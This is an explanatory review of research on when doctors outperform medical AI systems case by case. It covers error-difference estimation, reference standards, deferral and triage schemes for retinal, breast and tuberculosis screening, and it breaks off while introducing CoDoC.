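# When doctors beat the AI: differences in error from case to case, and whether they can be predicted

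## What it means for a case to favour the doctor

Medical AI systems read X-rays, scans and photographs of the eye, and language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) propose diagnoses from written descriptions of patients. Researchers usually judge such a system by giving it and a group of doctors the same cases and comparing their error rates. The system might err on 4% of cases and the doctors on 5.5%, but these averages don't show who was right on which case. A system with fewer errors overall can still miss a cancer that most radiologists would have seen. If a hospital could predict which cases carried this risk, it could let the system handle most cases and pass the rest to a clinician, a step researchers call deferral. They hope this will lead to complementarity, meaning that doctor and system together make fewer errors than either would alone because they err on different cases.

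### The difference on a single case

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, gave the comparison a precise form. For each case they estimated the probability that a doctor gets it wrong, and subtracted the probability that the model gets it wrong:

per-case error difference = Pr[doctor errs] − Pr[model errs]

A value of +0.3 means that a doctor is 30 percentage points more likely than the model to err on that case. A negative value means the case favours the doctor.

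The doctors' term is easy to estimate. Several doctors grade the same image independently, and the share who get it wrong is the estimated probability of error, so one wrong grade out of five gives 0.2. The estimate is coarse, since five doctors can only produce steps of 0.2. If doctors get an image wrong one time in ten, 59% of five-doctor panels will make no errors on it.

The model's error is harder to estimate, because a model normally returns the same answer each time it sees the same image. Its error is then either 0 or 1, and a confident mistake counts the same as a borderline one. Image-reading networks do produce a number between 0 and 1, but that number is often badly calibrated, meaning it does not match how often the network is right. Raghu and colleagues, who worked with retinal photographs of people with diabetes, used only the network's ranking of the images from most to least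 suspicious. They drew one doctor's grade at random for each image, counted how many of those grades called for a referral, and had the model refer that many images from the top of its list. They did this 2,000 times and defined the model's error on an image as the share of rounds in which the image landed on the wrong side of the cut-off. This method captures how close an image lies to the cut-off, but not what the model would do after retraining or with a second photograph of the same eye.

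### The answer treated as correct

Both terms need an answer to compare with. That answer can come from a biopsy or the later course of the illness, but for many images the only answer is the opinion of other doctors. Reporting guidance for medical imaging therefore recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" where labels can be uncertain, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026).

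*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the choice of standard matters. It describes three common ways to settle disagreements between graders: take the majority of their independent grades, let a senior doctor arbitrate, or have the graders discuss each disputed image until they agree. In the study, three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately and then discussed every disagreement. Compared with the grades they agreed on, each specialist alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote had caught 88%, and the remaining 12% were found only through discussion.

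If the majority vote misses disease, a case can appear to favour the wrong side. Suppose four of five doctors overlook a small bleed, while the fifth doctor and the model both see it. If the majority vote is the standard, the doctors' error is 0.2 and the model's is 1, so the case favours the doctors by 0.8. If the standard is correct, the doctors' error is 0.8 and the model's is 0, so the case favours the model by 0.8. The risk is greatest when the doctors being compared with the model also set the standard, because each doctor is then marked partly against their own answer. Krause and colleagues saw a related effect when they improved their model. Its AUC (the probability that it scores a diseased eye above a healthy one) rose from 0.942 to 0.986 when the standard was a verdict reached by discussion, and rose less when the standard was a majority vote.

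Disagreement among the labellers is also a problem, because on contested images the error difference depends heavily on who sat on the panel. With five different labellers, some of the cases that seem to favour the doctor would favour the AI instead. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled and three others had read. If the labellers split three to two, another radiologist with the same training should match the majority only about 60% of the time, however skilled. The results fit this. In spotting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the three outside radiologists were right on 98% of the images where the labellers were unanimous, against 72% for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the 50 images with a three-to-two split, the radiologists scored 67% and the two models 60% and 62%, so the gap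 shrank from 26 points to between five and seven.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, found that changing the labels used to judge accuracy could also change a study's conclusion. Fifty-one high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without AI help. Measured against the dataset's original labels, the help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then put 23 of the 50 images in the doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, the help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in the main analysis. The panel's members agreed poorly with one another, so their labels are not clearly better than the originals.

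### Three reasons a doctor can be right where the model is wrong

The doctor may have information that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work in the 1950s showed that simple formulas often predict better than experts, also gave the best-known example of this exception. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that human judgement likewise survives in high-stakes work because people often have information that is missing from the algorithm's data.

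Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such information in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, whom doctors had either admitted or sent home. A standard risk score uses nine facts, among them blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, swaps should worsen the decisions about as often as they improve them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse and 2 made them better. In those 42 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to need urgent treatment, die or come back within 30 days, and had sent the other home.

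The doctors were still no more accurate than the score. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients, against 55% for the doctors, and would have caught 98% of the bad outcomes, against their 99%. So a group can be less accurate on average and still have useful information. But the test compares doctors with only nine facts, and a model that read the whole medical record might capture the doctors' extra information. The test also doesn't account for the effect that admission itself may have on a patient's outcome.

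Many studies of medical images are designed to exclude the advantage of private knowledge about the patient. The doctors in the retinal study saw only the photograph, so such knowledge cannot explain their successes there.

A model may also fail because the case is unlike those it learned from. Outside medicine, *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people with image-recognition networks trained on ordinary photographs. When the test images were black silhouettes, people named 75% of the objects correctly and the networks averaged 54%. In a clinic, the unfamiliar case might be a rare disease or a new make of camera. Unusual images can mislead doctors too. Dust on a lens can look like an early lesion, and in the study by Krause and colleagues such artefacts accounted for a fifth of the errors in the ophthalmologists' majority grades. An unusual image therefore favours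 the doctor only if the model is more likely to misread it.

The remaining reason is chance. For example, the radiologist may happen to look at the right part of the film, or the model's score may fall just below the cut-off.

These reasons differ in how well they can be detected by a triage score, a number computed for each case before anyone knows the answer and used to decide who handles it. A score can often detect that an image is unfamiliar to the AI. It can't detect the doctor's private information from the image, but a hospital can record that such information exists, for instance that the radiologist has last year's scan to compare. No score can predict when the doctor will beat the AI by chance.

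### A thousand images with no hard cases

Chance alone can produce a fair number of cases that favour the doctor. Suppose a model makes 40 errors, scattered at random, on 1,000 images, and five doctors each err on 5.5% of the images, independently of one another and of the model. These rates are close to those in the retinal study. In this example, no image is harder than any other for the model or the doctors.

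The model's error is 1 on each of the 40 images it gets wrong. The doctors' error is lower unless all five are wrong, which happens about once in two million images, so all 40 favour the doctors. On the other 960 images the model's error is 0, and an image favours the model if any of the five doctors gets it wrong. The chance that all five are right is 0.945 to the fifth power, or 0.754. About 723 of these images therefore favour neither side, and 237 favour the model.

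If the answers were known, sending one doctor exactly the 40 images the model gets wrong would cut the errors from 40 to about 2. This is ideal triage, which sorts images by the true error difference. Because it needs the answers, it only marks an upper limit on what triage can achieve. Without the answers, any 40 images are as good a choice as any others. Sending 40 at random to a doctor leaves about 38 errors among the images the model keeps and adds about 2 from the doctor, for a total slightly above the 40 the model would have made alone.

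Geirhos and colleagues found that people agree on which pictures are hard well beyond what chance would produce, and doctors probably do too. If all five doctors failed on the same 55 images, and the model's errors still fell at random, about 38 images would favour the doctors and 53 the model. The model's count has dropped by more than three-quarters and the doctors' count has barely moved, although nobody's error rate has changed. The doctors' count reaches zero only if they fail on every image that the model fails on. By arithmetic alone, then, a minority of images will almost certainly favour the doctors, and we can't infer much from its size about whether a hospital could make use of it.

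Researchers can check whether the errors overlap more or less than chance predicts. In the baseline given by Geirhos and colleagues, two independent observers with accuracies p and q are both right or both wrong on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the cases. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent observers who are each 95% accurate agree in this sense on 90.5% of items. In the thousand-image example, the figure for the model and any one doctor is 90.9%. Unrelated errors produce overlap near that level, so it gives no sign that anyone could identify the cases that favour the doctor beforehand. To test that, researchers need to fix a triage score on one set of cases and see on fresh ones whether the doctors do better where the score predicts they should.

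### Three different "shares for humans"

Studies report the percentage of cases that "should go to humans", but they define it in different ways. It can be the share of cases in which a doctor is less likely to err than the AI (4% in the example above), the size of a subgroup in which doctors score better on average, or the share that a cost calculation assigns to doctors.

The three can give very different results on the same data. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 images are blurred, and that the model gets 12 of these wrong while the doctors' average error on them is 8%. On the other 900, the model makes 28 errors, or 3.1%, and the doctors err on 5.2%. The subgroup that favours doctors is then 10% of the images, although the model reads 88 of those 100 correctly. A doctor's reading of a blurred image prevents 0.04 errors on average, which is worth $40 if an error costs $1,000. If a reading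 costs $5, the calculation sends 10% of the images to doctors, and if it costs $50, it sends none. If the hospital also counts a machine's error as twice as bad as a doctor's, a doctor's reading of an unblurred image becomes worth $10, and at $5 a reading the calculation sends every image to doctors, even though neither the model's accuracy nor the doctors' has changed.

### The basic rule

A case should go to the doctor or the AI, whichever has the lower expected error after allowing for the cost of the doctor's time. With equal weights and no cost for readings, all that matters is which expected error is lower. When readings do have a cost, the doctor's advantage must be large enough to justify that cost.

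Raghu and colleagues fix the number of doctor readings available instead of setting a price. They rank cases by the estimated difference between the model's error and the doctor's, give the model those where its advantage is largest, and use the readings on the rest. A separate weight lets the planner treat a machine's error as worse than a doctor's. The doctor's expected error also depends on effort, because each case the model takes frees a reading that can go to a second or third opinion on a hard image. The model's error should then be compared with the error of as many doctors as the hospital can spare for that image, which may be well below the error of one.

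## Retinal photographs: the 2019 study that measured the difference case by case

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early enough. Screening clinics photograph the retina, and a grader scores each photograph on a five-point scale: 1 for no retinopathy, 2 for mild, 3 for moderate, 4 for severe and 5 for proliferative disease, in which fragile new vessels grow. Disease graded 3 or higher is referable, meaning that the patient needs to see a specialist. Raghu and colleagues reduced the task to deciding whether the disease was referable, so each doctor and the model were either right or wrong on each photograph.

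### The model and the test photographs

The model was a convolutional neural network, a common type for images, first trained to recognise everyday objects. The researchers then trained it on a large collection of retinal photographs, most of which had grades from one to three doctors. For each photograph, the network learned to predict the distribution of the doctors' grades. If the grades were 2, 3 and 3, the target was a probability of one third for grade 2 and two thirds for grade 3. The sum of the network's probabilities for grades 3, 4 and 5 is *m*, its estimated probability that the eye needs referral.

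The test set was much smaller but had many more grades per image. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) reports that a photograph typically had more than ten separate grades, mostly from specialists, and a verdict that three doctors had reached by discussion. That verdict, which served as the reference standard, came from the work of Krause and colleagues, who had prepared two such sets, of 1,958 and 3,737 images. The 2019 paper does not give the size of the set it used. Because the test graders were mostly specialists, doctors in an ordinary screening clinic might make more errors. In the training collection, the doctors disagreed about referral on more than one image in five.

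To turn *m* into a decision, the researchers chose a cut-off at which the model referred as many patients as the doctors' majority vote did, so a clinic that adopted the model would need no extra specialist appointments. But if the doctors refer too few patients, the model will too. The specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues, for instance, missed many diseased eyes but wrongly referred only about 1% of the others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 eyes are diseased, and that the doctors' majority refers 90 of them and no healthy ones. Even a model that ranks every diseased eye above every healthy one can refer only 90, so it misses ten. Any of those ten that at least one doctor spotted then counts in the doctors' favour.

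### The model's error on one photograph

Raghu and colleagues estimated the model's error from 2,000 rounds, each with its own number of referrals drawn at random from the doctors' grades. Let *p* be the share of rounds in which the model referred a given image. Its error is 1 − *p* if the verdict was to refer and *p* if it was not. (The main text of the paper has these two cases the wrong way round, but the step-by-step version in the appendix is correct.)

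The number of referrals changes little from round to round, so few images ever cross the cut-off. If the doctors split 70 to 30 on 300 of 2,000 images and agree on the rest, the number of referrals has a standard deviation of about 8. In 95% of rounds, the cut-off moves at most 16 places up or down the ranking. Only about 30 images lie in that band, and the model's error is 0 or 1 on nearly all the others.

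This helps explain how many images favoured the doctors. As in the thousand-image example, almost every image the model gets wrong favours them, so the share favouring the doctors should be close to the model's error rate, plus a few images near the cut-off. The results fit this: on the main test set, the model erred on about 4% of images, and about 5% favoured the doctors. On a second set, both figures were about 10%. The share favouring the doctors probably doubled because the model's measured error rate more than doubled, so we can't infer that the doctors had any special skill on the second set.

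The second set also had a weaker reference standard. No panel had discussed its images, so the researchers took the majority vote of half the grades as the reference answer and used the other half to measure the doctors' errors. The individual grades were noisier. Some of the model's apparent errors on this set may therefore be mistakes by the doctors who supplied the answer.

### Dividing the photographs between model and doctors

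Raghu and colleagues wrote the planner's task as an optimisation problem. Let S be the set of photographs that the model handles alone and T the set that goes to doctors. Let g(x) be the model's error on photograph x, and f(x, k) the error when k doctors read it. If the clinic has B doctor readings to spend, it should choose S, T and the number of readings k(x) for each photograph in T so as to

minimise: sum of g(x) over S + sum of f(x, k(x)) over T

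subject to: sum of k(x) over T ≤ B

with every photograph in exactly one of the two sets. Full automation is the special case in which T is empty, and a clinic without AI is the case in which S is empty.

Nobody knows f(x, k) for every photograph and every number of doctors, so the researchers simplified by giving each photograph in T the same number of readings. If the budget is c readings for each of the N photographs and the model takes a share α of them, each photograph in T gets c/(1 − α) readings. For example, with a budget of one reading per photograph and half of the photographs automated, each of the others gets two. Any spare readings go to the photographs that the triage score ranks as hardest.

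Now imagine that the model reads everything, and then hand the photographs in T to the doctors. The total error changes by the sum, over T, of

τ(x) = f(x, c/(1 − α)) − g(x)

The triage score of a photograph is the doctors' expected error on it minus the model's. Total expected error is smallest when the doctors get the photographs with the lowest scores and the model keeps the αN photographs with the highest. The planner then tries different values of α and picks the best.

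In the experiments, the researchers ranked the photographs by the difference between a single doctor's error and the model's, however many doctors would read each one. This can wrongly assign a photograph to the model or to the doctors. If each doctor errs on an image with probability 0.3 and the model with probability 0.25, the model is better than one doctor, but a majority of three independent doctors errs with probability 0.216 and is better than the model. Adding doctors can also make an error more likely. If each errs with probability 0.6, a majority of three errs with probability 0.648.

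The formula gives a machine's errors extra weight by multiplying the model's part of the total by a factor λ, so λ = 2 makes those errors count double. The factor is the same for a missed disease and an unnecessary referral, although Raghu and colleagues had written in 2018 that failing to refer a patient who needs it is the most serious mistake.

*MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) makes that distinction for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The system scores the choice to pass a photograph to a doctor as the doctor's expected loss from error, plus a penalty for using the doctor's time, minus the model's expected loss from error. A missed glaucoma counts as a greater loss than a false alarm. The system also chooses which of the available doctors should read the photograph. On 899 test photographs from three collections, it had a lower total loss than the model alone. However, only one collection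 included ophthalmologists' own diagnoses, so the overall result is weaker evidence about real doctors than it appears.

### Predicting the errors before the answer is known

Because a clinic doesn't know the correct diagnosis in advance, Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks, one to predict the doctors' error and one to predict the diagnostic network's. Both took as input the diagnostic network's internal summary of the photograph, from the layer just before its output.

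The first of these networks came out of the group's 2018 work on medical second opinions, in which Raghu and colleagues compared two ways to predict which photographs doctors would disagree about. One method trains a network to predict the spread of grades and then calculates the disagreement from that spread, while the other trains a network on the disagreement itself. The direct method did better, with an AUC of 78.1% against 76.6%.

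The researchers also proved that predicting disagreement directly should work better when doctors know things that the image doesn't show. Suppose two equal-sized groups of patients have identical photographs but different medical histories. All the doctors grade the first group 1 and the second group 3, so they never disagree about any patient. A network trained to predict grades from the photograph predicts an even split between 1 and 3, so the disagreement calculated from its prediction is high. A network trained on the disagreement itself learns that there is none. The direct method also did better in a test on ordinary pictures, where nothing was hidden from the network and the labels became less reliable as the pictures became blurrier. On pictures of house numbers, it scored 88.0% against 75.8%.

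The scores also worked on the images whose verdicts were reached by discussion. Raghu and colleagues ranked these images by how far the individual grades lay from the verdict, then checked how closely other rankings matched. The direct method's ranking matched about as well as one made from five doctors' grades per image, and the two-step method's matched about as well as one made from four. A clinic could therefore learn roughly which photographs are hard for doctors without paying five doctors to grade each one.

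Predicted disagreement is an imperfect guide to error. If each doctor errs on an image with probability *p*, two doctors disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% whether *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. Doctors are therefore as likely to disagree on an image that nine in ten get wrong as on one that nine in ten get right. Triage may send the first kind of image to the doctors, whose majority vote would then almost certainly be wrong. Such images were not common enough to make the prediction useless. In the 2018 study, the best AUC for predicting from direct scores where the doctors' majority grade would differ from the verdict was 81%.

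The second network, which predicts the diagnostic model's error, was trained in a way that had a similar weakness. For each training image, Raghu and colleagues recorded whether the diagnostic model's decision matched the doctors' grades. If a doctor was wrong and the model right, they still recorded an error by the model, which teaches the network to send such images to doctors. The diagnostic model had also already trained on the images used to train the second network, and models usually make fewer errors on images they have trained on than on new ones.

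A much simpler triage score is *m*(1 − *m*), a standard measure of how uncertain the model is. It is 0.25 when *m* is 0.5, 0.09 when *m* is 0.9, and about 0.01 when *m* is 0.99. The model handles the photographs with the lowest scores and the doctors get the rest. The score requires no extra training, but it includes no information about the doctors, so it can't distinguish a photograph that is hard for everyone from one that is hard only for the model. It also peaks when *m* is 0.5, and the cut-off for referral may be elsewhere.

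### What the combination achieved

The doctors alone erred on about 5.5% of the photographs, the model alone on about 4%, and the best combination on about 3.5%. Combinations made fewer errors than either the doctors or the model over a range of values of α, with either triage score, and the two trained predictors did better than *m*(1 − *m*). The conclusions didn't change when the researchers counted the model's decision as one more vote on the doctors' images, or when they used lower thresholds for combining the grades.

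The combination made five fewer errors per 1,000 photographs than the model alone, which needs no doctors. The fewest readings the study tested was one per photograph, so avoiding those five errors took at least 1,000 readings, or 200 per error. Compared with doctors who read everything themselves, the combination avoided 20 errors for the same number of readings. The case for the combination is therefore strong in a clinic that already employs these doctors, but much weaker in one that would have to hire them.

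The improvement is also small in absolute terms. If the test set had 1,958 images, the difference between 4% and 3.5% is about ten images. The researchers chose α by trying many values on the test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. A stricter test would choose α on one set of images and measure the error on another.

Ideal triage did much better than either practical score. Raghu and colleagues concluded that better prediction of who will err might improve care more than further small gains in the model's accuracy. That may be right, but the gap between ideal triage and the practical scores overstates how much a better predictor could achieve. Some images were human-favouring only by chance, and the study took the doctors' simulated readings from the same grades it had used to calculate the true difference. If the ten doctors who graded an image happened to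 do well on it, ideal triage sent it to doctors, and the simulated reading came from one of those ten. New doctors might not have done as well.

### Choosing photographs or adding doctors

The combination can reduce errors by sending doctors the photographs on which a doctor is better than the model, and by assigning several doctors to each of those photographs. Only the first requires predicting when a single doctor will beat the model. The 3.5% includes both effects.

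Having several doctors read each selected photograph can reduce errors even when one doctor does no better than the model on those photographs. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs and a budget of 1,000 readings, and the triage score sends 200 photographs to the doctors. The model would make 40 errors on the full set, 30 of them on these 200. One doctor would also make 30 errors on the 200, an error rate of 15%, so with one doctor per photograph the total is still 40. But the budget allows five readings for each. If the doctors err independently, a majority of five is wrong on only 2.7% of the 200, or about 5 photographs, and the total falls to about 15.

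The gain is smaller if the doctors make the same mistakes. Suppose that every doctor misreads the same 20 of the 200 photographs, and that each doctor's other 10 errors are spread at random over the remaining 180. A majority of five would still be wrong on those 20 and on almost none of the others, so the total would be about 30. A single doctor who made only 20 errors on the 200 photographs would give the same total with 200 readings instead of 1,000.

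Data from Krause and colleagues suggest that adding specialists helps a lot on retinal photographs. The majority vote of their three specialists caught 88% of the eyes with referable disease, more than any one of them caught alone. If their misses had been independent, the vote would have caught 87% to 89%. But the specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed, so a diseased eye that all three missed was counted as healthy, and these figures leave out those shared errors.

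The reallocation in the 2019 study was a simulation. The doctors had graded an ordinary mix of photographs, and the researchers later reused some of those grades as if the doctors had read only the hard photographs. In a real clinic, the doctors would know that the model had removed the easy photographs, and they might look more carefully or refer more patients because they expected more disease. The doctors in the study also never saw the model's answer, and when several of them graded the same photograph, they did so separately, without discussing it.

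### Photographs on which the model made no errors

Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by triage score, starting with those most suitable for the model, and measured how far down the ranking the model could go before it made an error. With *m*(1 − *m*) as the score, it made no errors on the first 35% of the photographs. With the two trained predictors, it made none on the first 44%. The error counts were averaged over three training runs of the whole system, and an average of zero means that none of the three copies made an error, so each copy was error-free over at least these shares.

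Chance can't explain this, because if the model's errors had been scattered at random through a ranking of 1,958 photographs, the first would have appeared after about 25 photographs on average, or just over 1% of the set. The scores clearly identify photographs that are easy for the model. Even a planner who sees a machine's error as far worse than a doctor's could leave these photographs to the model, which is why the researchers emphasised them.

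The researchers found the 35% and 44% by looking for the first error, but a clinic would have to decide where to stop before it knew the answers. Even with a stopping point fixed in advance, finding no errors in about 860 photographs (44% of 1,958) would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.35%, or one in 290. *RetinaGuard* (2026), a system that screens for several retinal diseases, limits the rate of unsafe automatic decisions by choosing the cut-off with a statistical method called conformal risk control. Such a limit normally depends on new photographs resembling those used to set it.

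An error-free subset also doesn't show that doctors should read the rest. If the model makes no errors on 44% of the photographs and errs on 4% overall, its error rate on the other 56% is about 7%. If the doctors were also always right on those 44%, their error rate on the rest would be almost 10%. A single doctor would beat the model on the rest only if more than about a quarter of that doctor's errors fell on the photographs that the model always got right. Doctors could therefore skip the error-free subset, but who should read the remaining photographs still depends on the difference between the doctors' and the model's errors on them.

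On the second test set, the error-free subsets were smaller. In one of the three retrained copies, the trained predictors placed two of the model's errors about 10% of the way down the ranking, which lowered the error-free share in the averaged results from 24% to 10%. Raghu and colleagues pointed out that if they allowed for these two errors, the trained predictors did about as well as *m*(1 − *m*), or slightly better. The model may also have been right on both photographs, since the reference answers came from a majority of the doctors rather than from a discussion.

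Still, a clinic that had promised to automate only error-free photographs could have broken that promise just by retraining the system, with the same patients, cameras and training images. The example suggests that a clinic should measure the error-free share again after every update, and that it can learn little about the copy it will use from an average over several copies. Three copies are too few to estimate how often such a failure would happen.

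### Later comparisons on retinal photographs

Later studies have compared doctors and AI on the same retinal photographs, though none repeats the 2019 calculation exactly. In *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave 300 photographs to 47 general ophthalmologists, five trained graders who were not doctors, and an AI system. Five retina specialists supplied the reference standard. For referable diabetic retinopathy, the AI had a higher AUC than the ophthalmologists, 0.990 against 0.954. But at the cut-off used, the AI got 20 photographs wrong, while the ophthalmologists' majority decision was wrong on 5, so the majority was right and the AI wrong on at least 15 photographs, or 5%. Nineteen of the AI's 20 errors were unnecessary referrals, and a higher cut-off would probably have removed some of them. The share of cases in which doctors beat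 the AI therefore depends on a setting that the clinic can change.

Some of the unnecessary referrals may matter little to patients. A reviewer examined 18 of them. Ten of the eyes had only microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark mild retinopathy, and the other eight had a different disease, such as late macular degeneration, that a specialist might want to see anyway. The human graders had a different weakness. Li and colleagues found 17 photographs of referable retinopathy that more than a fifth of the graders missed, and ten of these showed swelling in the central retina. The graders, the ophthalmologists and the AI all got a few of the same photographs wrong. The sample contained far more disease than a normal screening clinic would see, so none of these shares should be applied to such a clinic.

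Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, tested a simple form of triage on 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Doctors would not look at a photograph if the AI found no disease in it. Three retina specialists had already graded every photograph, so the researchers could simulate how the triage would have affected each specialist's results. They judged each specialist against the other two and excluded photographs on which those two disagreed. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the software.

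For diabetic retinopathy, the specialists had to read only 7% to 8% of the photographs, but their average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. According to the published figures, the drop came from 15 photographs that the AI cleared, out of the 417 in which all three specialists had found disease. These are about as clear as cases favouring humans get, because three specialists independently saw the disease and the AI did not. They make up 0.2% of the set but 3.6% of the 417 diseased eyes, which is the figure that matters to a patient with the disease.

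The arrangement reduced the total number of errors for the first and third specialists, adding the 15 misses but removing 21 false alarms. For the second, who had made no false alarms, it only added the misses. A triage rule that lowers one doctor's error count can therefore raise a colleague's on nearly the same photographs. Setting the AI's cut-off to catch 99.5% of disease instead of 99% reduced the loss of sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy from about three percentage points to about one, and the specialists had to read 8% to 9% of the photographs.

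The same group reused the photographs, with a reference standard that the specialists and a senior colleague had settled by reviewing disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports 109 errors by the AI on 6,857 photographs: 72 false alarms and 37 missed eyes. A majority vote of the AI and two specialists corrected 65 to 70 of the false alarms, depending on which two specialists took part, but only 17 to 20 of the misses.

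The specialists missed disease unusually often in the eyes that the AI missed. In Park and colleagues' published counts, any two of the specialists both found disease in 82% to 90% of the eyes that at least two of the three called diseased. At that rate, a pair should have both found disease in 30 or more of the 37 eyes the AI missed. They did so in about half, so doctors and AI tend to miss the same eyes, and sending those eyes to a doctor helps less than the doctor's average accuracy would suggest.

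Some studies can't detect such shared errors. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with 13 graders from a national screening programme. If the algorithm and the grader agreed on a photograph and no specialist had reviewed it, the researchers took the shared grade as correct, so any error they shared counted as a success for both.

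Baek and colleagues also found that the AI caught less diabetic retinopathy than intended. The company had set the cut-off on separate photographs to catch 99% of cases, but on the Seoul photographs the AI caught 93.1%. It missed 37 of 538 diseased eyes, when a hospital would have expected it to miss about five. The researchers suggest this happened because the patients and cameras differed from those in the development data and because the reference standard was stricter. On photographs from the same hospital, the AI caught 99.4% of blocked retinal veins, so a hospital that had checked it only on blocked veins would not have noticed the drop for diabetic retinopathy.

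## Breast and tuberculosis screening: a system that learns when to defer to clinicians

In the retinal study, Raghu and colleagues trained the diagnostic network first and the networks that predicted errors afterwards. Other researchers train the diagnostic model together with the part that decides when to hand over a case, an approach called learning to defer. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) traces this approach to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel.

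### Training a model to hand over cases

A learning-to-defer system has a classifier, which proposes a diagnosis, and a deferral rule, which decides whether the patient gets that diagnosis or a doctor's. To train it, researchers need the image, the correct answer and a doctor's answer for each past case. They then try to minimise

errors by the classifier on the cases it keeps + errors by the doctor on the cases passed on

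and can add a fixed charge for each case passed on. Because the doctor's errors count too, the system gains nothing by passing on a case that the doctor would also get wrong.

This total is hard to minimise directly. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a smooth substitute. They treat "pass to the doctor" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses, and the network gives each answer a probability. The loss on one case is

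−log(probability of the correct diagnosis) − D × log(probability of passing the case on)

where D is 1 if the doctor got the case right and 0 if not.

Suppose that for some kind of image, the likeliest diagnosis is correct 90% of the time and the doctor is right 95% of the time. The average loss is smallest when the network's probabilities are proportional to the true probability of each diagnosis and, for passing the case on, to the doctor's accuracy. The diagnoses' probabilities add up to 1, so the doctor's 0.95 brings the total to 1.95. The likeliest diagnosis therefore gets 0.90/1.95, or 0.46, and passing the case on gets 0.95/1.95, or 0.49, so the case goes to the doctor. If the doctor were right only 80% of the time, the figures would be 0.50 and 0.44, and the classifier would keep the case. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the substitute loss leads to the basic rule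 that whoever is less likely to err should handle the case. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on chest X-rays, among other data, but with simulated doctors.

The network also gives an estimate of the doctor's accuracy. If it passes a case on with probability *d*, the implied accuracy is *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 0.95 in the example. But *d* can exceed 0.5, and the implied accuracy is then more than 100%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, avoided this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each possible answer. On 10,015 skin-lesion images, their estimates of the doctor's error were much closer to the true values. The "doctor" was again simulated, by a neural network that was right on 74% of the images and could also use details such as the patient's age.

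### The best rule, and the best model to go with it

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that, for any given model, no rule does better than ranking cases by the per-case error difference, as Raghu and colleagues did. A case should go to a doctor if the model's expected loss exceeds the doctor's by more than a threshold *t*. If doctors have time for every case, *t* is zero. If they can take only 10% of cases, *t* rises until no more than 10% qualify. The main difficulty is estimating the difference in expected loss for each case.

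The doctor's expected loss must be the average of individual doctors' losses, because the error of their average opinion can be misleading. If half the doctors grade an image 1, half grade it 3, and the correct grade is 2, the average grade is right although every doctor is wrong.

Okati and colleagues also showed that a model trained to work alone can be the wrong model to pair with doctors. For example, a simple model might call every breast lump above a certain size suspicious. With a cut-off of 8 mm, it might make 25 errors on 800 women with ordinary breast tissue and 30 on 200 women with dense tissue. With a cut-off of 10 mm, it might make 10 and 60 errors. Working alone, the model makes fewer errors at 8 mm, 55 against 70. But if doctors read the scans of the women with dense tissue, the model should use 10 mm, because it then makes 10 errors on the other women instead of 25.

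The general proof follows the same idea. Training stops when the changes that some cases would make to the model's settings cancel out the changes that others would make. If some of these cases go to doctors, the changes no longer cancel out, and the model can improve on the cases it keeps. A model that could already give the best possible answer on every case would gain nothing, so the benefit depends on how much the model has to compromise between cases. Okati and colleagues measured the benefit in content moderation and scientific discovery but not in medicine.

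Their rule needs the correct answer and the doctor's answer, which nobody has for a new patient, so they trained another network to imitate the rule. Another obstacle is that hospitals usually buy a finished AI product, and regulations or the manufacturer's terms may forbid them to retrain it.

### CoDoC: adding deferral to a finished product

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a system that uses a diagnostic AI's confidence score for each case to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or send the case to the clinic's usual readers. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged. To set it up, a hospital needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the correct answer from a biopsy or laboratory test for each past case, but not the images. Most of the researchers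 worked at Google, which funded the study, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2023.

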